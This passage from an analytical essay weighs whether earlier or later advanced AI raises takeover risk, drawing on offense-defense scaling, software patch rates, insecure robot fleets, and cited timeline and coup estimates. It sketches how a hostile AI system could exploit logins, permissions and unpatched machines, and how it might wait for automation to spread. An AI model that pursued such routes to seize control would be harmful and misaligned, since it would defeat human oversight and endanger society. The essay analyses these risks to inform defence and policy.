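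### Why more investment can help attackers first

The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same if attackers and defenders both double their strength, since a/d doesn't change. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this is often wrong, because the balance can depend on how much both sides invest as well as on the ratio between them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall. If a country can afford to wall only half its border, invaders will go through the other half, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

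They find the same pattern in software. Suppose that a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and should expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

of them. If N is 100 and both sides always invest equally, the attacker's position changes like this:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
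|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides invest more in searching a large program for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "OD-scaling" (offensive-then-defensive scaling). It occurs when fully protecting any one point stops attacks there, the defender has the resources to protect every point, and an attack fails if every point holds.

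This theory suggests that a short delay could be worse than a long one, because better AI tools increase the number of flaws both sides can find. If the world is now in the upper rows of the table, a few more years might move it towards the middle, where attackers do best, and many more years might move it towards the bottom. However, time alone does not determine how far down the table the world has moved.

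Garfinkel and Dafoe also give a reason to expect defenders to benefit sooner. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw both have found is no use to the attacker. For this reason, they consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they expect it to clearly favour defenders, provided defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones.

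Others doubt that more investment will end up favouring defence. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which a defender's spending on AI can increase an attacker's return on AI, because the attacker's AI also weakens the defender's. An early defensive advantage can then shrink as both sides invest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that AI built for defence may speed up attacks, with sometimes unpredictable effects.

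### Fast patches and slow machines

Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, but at present they do not. By November 2026, maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

The model can account for incomplete repair. Let r be the share of known flaws that defenders repair. When both sides find x flaws out of N, the attacker can still use x × (1 − r × x/N) of them. If r is 12% and both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can use 88, whereas full repair would leave none. If r is below a half, the number of usable flaws keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. Investment in finding flaws would then help attackers throughout, without the later stage in which it favours defenders.

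Well-staffed companies repair a much larger share of their flaws. Even so, the calculation suggests that repairing flaws now matters more than finding them in determining which side gains from better AI.

Majumdar and Chavan reach a related conclusion about defending AI systems. They assume that each round of testing has at least a fixed chance of finding each remaining weakness, that defenders repair whatever they find, and that later updates never undo a repair. If the number of possible attacks is finite, defenders eventually cover all of them. With a 5% chance per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of covering 1,000 possible attacks, and 369 are enough for a million. Defenders can therefore manage even a very large number of possible attacks if that number stops growing.

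If the attack surface grows without limit, defenders can eventually cover any particular attack, but some other attack will always be possible. An automating world more closely resembles this case, since companies keep adding devices, connections and permissions. Still, defenders can make an attack surface much safer without removing every flaw, and a hostile system that needed to take over many kinds of machine would need many flaws at the same time.

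Old machines fit the theory worst, because many cannot receive repairs. How many remain in use depends heavily on when manufacturers start making secure products. Suppose factories keep installing about 603,000 robots a year, each robot lasts twelve years, and none of today's 5 million is secure. If every robot sold from the start of 2028 were secure, about 1.8 million insecure ones would still be in use at the end of 2036. If the change came at the start of 2034, there would be 5.4 million, more than now.

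New machines also spread slowly, whereas a business can start using generative AI by subscribing (The Irish Times, *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*, 2026). So a hostile system's means of action would probably grow fastest where they consist of logins, budgets and permissions. Owners can change those in an afternoon if they know about them and can do without the software for a while.

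Many owners may not make the effort to defend their systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory to organisations that lag behind in security, and notes that defenders' later advantage depends on companies investing in defence. Leading technology companies generally do, but a small water company may not, and attackers can choose to target it. Averages can hide this, because a could greatly exceed d for the least protected tenth of essential services even if d exceeded a everywhere else.

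Physical combat between machines might never reach the stage that favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, 20 missiles out of 100 get through, and 200 out of 1,000. The ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors therefore favours the attacker, however many there already are.

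Drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn, so enough defensive drones might be able to protect a target completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. If complete protection is impossible, a world with ten times as many drones on every side would be more dangerous, even with the same ratio of attackers to defenders.

### What Forethought expects

The most direct comparison of early and late arrival is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought labels a rough research note. It is about where people who want AI to go well should concentrate their efforts, and it compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

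The paper concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower on longer timelines. More people and money would go into preventing takeover, and society would know more about alignment, cybersecurity and other relevant subjects. The paper also predicts that AI will improve less abruptly if it arrives later. Slower progress would make it easier to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and strengthen important systems against attack. It would also give institutions more time to react.

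The note's main reason for doubt is that today's methods might be unusually safe. Developers first train current models on human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. AI that arrives soon is more likely to be built with today's methods, so q might be lower now than it will be later. In the note's view, this does not outweigh the other considerations.

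They also ask whether it would help if AI at today's level had longer to spread before anything much stronger arrived, and they weakly expect that it would. Governments might make better decisions with AI tools, for instance, and better biological defences might make up for easier access to biological weapons. This is the closest the note comes to the argument about later arrival, but it is about the spread of AI software. Its takeover estimate leaves out robots and automated factories, so the note gives an opinion about q and d but omits much of a.

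The note also discusses misuse, and one of its two authors roughly estimates the chance of a coup in the United States if the country has become dominant through AI. The table adds some of that author's other estimates. A "decisive advantage" means a lead so large that no rival could resist, and "extreme concentration of power" means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.

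| One author's guesses, by date of fully automated AI research | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US coup, if the US is dominant | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Chance that the US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance that China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Overall chance of extreme concentration of power, if no AI takeover happens | 24% | 20% | 25% |

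The bottom row hardly changes, although the top row seems to show that waiting greatly reduces the danger of a coup. This author expects China to be more likely to lead if AI arrives later, and thinks a Chinese lead would produce extreme concentration of power about half the time. The other author's figures are lower but follow a similar pattern, at about 20%, 14% and 20%. On these guesses, the effect of a delay on misuse depends more on which country leads than on how many robots exist when AI arrives.

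All these figures are guesses. Forethought calls some of the note's other numbers "illegible guesses", and the coup estimates have no firmer basis. Forethought says it might have ranked the three dates differently if it had done the whole calculation on another day.

Waiting also increases the risk of other catastrophes, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. They put that risk at 1.5% and 3% if advanced AI arrives in 2027, and at 4.5% and 5% if it arrives in 2045. By their figures, an 18-year delay would therefore add two or three percentage points of risk, cancelling most of the three-point reduction in the more favourable worked example above.

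### The best case that later is worse

The strongest argument that later arrival would be more dangerous is that today's methods may have reached a limit. If advanced AI takes twenty more years, researchers may have had to find other methods. Much of what they had learned about aligning the old models might not apply to the new ones, and the advantage of training on human writing could disappear, so q might not fall at all.

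Specialised machines and delegated decisions could spread throughout those twenty years without the new methods, and general-purpose robots might too. They would then already be in place when the new kind of AI arrived.

Meanwhile, software repairs, robot security standards and training in manual operation could all fall behind. If q stayed at 30%, defences did not improve overall and automation tripled the odds of success, s would rise from 20% to 43%. The risk would then be about 13%, more than twice as high as with early arrival.

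Each of these developments is plausible by itself, but the argument depends on several of them happening together. Society would have to be competent enough to automate much of its economy over twenty years, yet make almost no overall progress in protecting it. This has happened before on a smaller scale, when companies connected old industrial equipment to the internet. But machines that intruders could easily take over would probably cause many smaller disasters during those twenty years, giving insurers, customers and governments strong reasons to respond.

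The case is also stronger for an unplanned delay than for a deliberate pause. If governments stopped AI development while today's methods were still working, researchers could continue to study the kind of models that would eventually become advanced AI, and their findings would be much more likely to remain useful. A pause could lose this advantage if limits on large training runs pushed developers towards very different methods.

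### Earlier AI or more careful automation?

Someone who accepts the case above could try to build advanced AI before the robots arrive. They could instead try to make automation safer, so that a later AI system would have less it could use.

On the earlier numbers, early arrival has a risk of 6%, and later arrival with careless automation (q = 20%, a = 3, d = 1.5) has a risk of 6.7%. If careful automation reduces a to 1.5 and raises d to 3, the risk of later arrival falls to 2.2%. On these invented figures, careful automation reduces the risk by 4.5 percentage points and hurrying reduces it by 0.7.

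The reason for the difference matters more than the exact numbers. Building AI earlier avoids some automation but gives up the years of alignment research that would have lowered q. Making automation safer keeps those years, and would also help if advanced AI arrived early anyway or if the only attackers were people.

Hurrying to build advanced AI before robots are widespread would not keep them scarce for long either. Advanced AI would probably speed up automation, and a misaligned system that arrived early might wait for people to build what it needed. The machines would then spread over a few years instead of a few decades, leaving much less time to secure them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that human decisions and institutions would not speed up along with technology. It imagines the last century's events happening ten times as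 fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

The strongest argument for earlier AI is medical and has little to do with robots. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 620 million over ten years, and that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. If it raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would increase the expected lifespan of people now alive unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%. If it added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33%.

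These calculations count only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk of extinction. Bostrom emphasises in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

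Even in Bostrom's models, the best course for many parameter values is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

A short pause would leave little time for ordinary automation to spread. The number of factory robots in use grew by 9% in 2025. If the odds of a successful attack rose by the same 9% during a one-year pause and defences did not improve, s would go from 20% to about 21%. The pause would break even if it reduced q from 30% to 28%. The argument about automation is therefore much weaker against a one-year pause than against a twenty-year delay.

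It would become stronger if companies could use very capable AI to build robots during the pause. If that doubled the odds of success within a year, q would have to fall to 18% to break even. Governments that paused the development of stronger models might therefore also want to limit the use of existing ones to expand robot production, at least until the new robots met a security standard.

Automating more carefully would be difficult because a very large number of people would have to cooperate. A few companies and governments could decide to build advanced AI sooner, whereas millions of businesses decide what to automate, and those that spend money on security may lose customers to those that don't. But a few robot makers, software suppliers and operators of essential services account for a large part of the danger, so rules for them could reduce it considerably without covering every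 small workshop. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends a similar approach to cybersecurity, arguing that it is more useful to develop technology and policy that shift the balance towards defence than to work out whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

If nobody could make automation more careful, the choice would be between early arrival and careless automation. In the worked example, that choice is between 6% and 6.7%, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the numbers used to calculate it.
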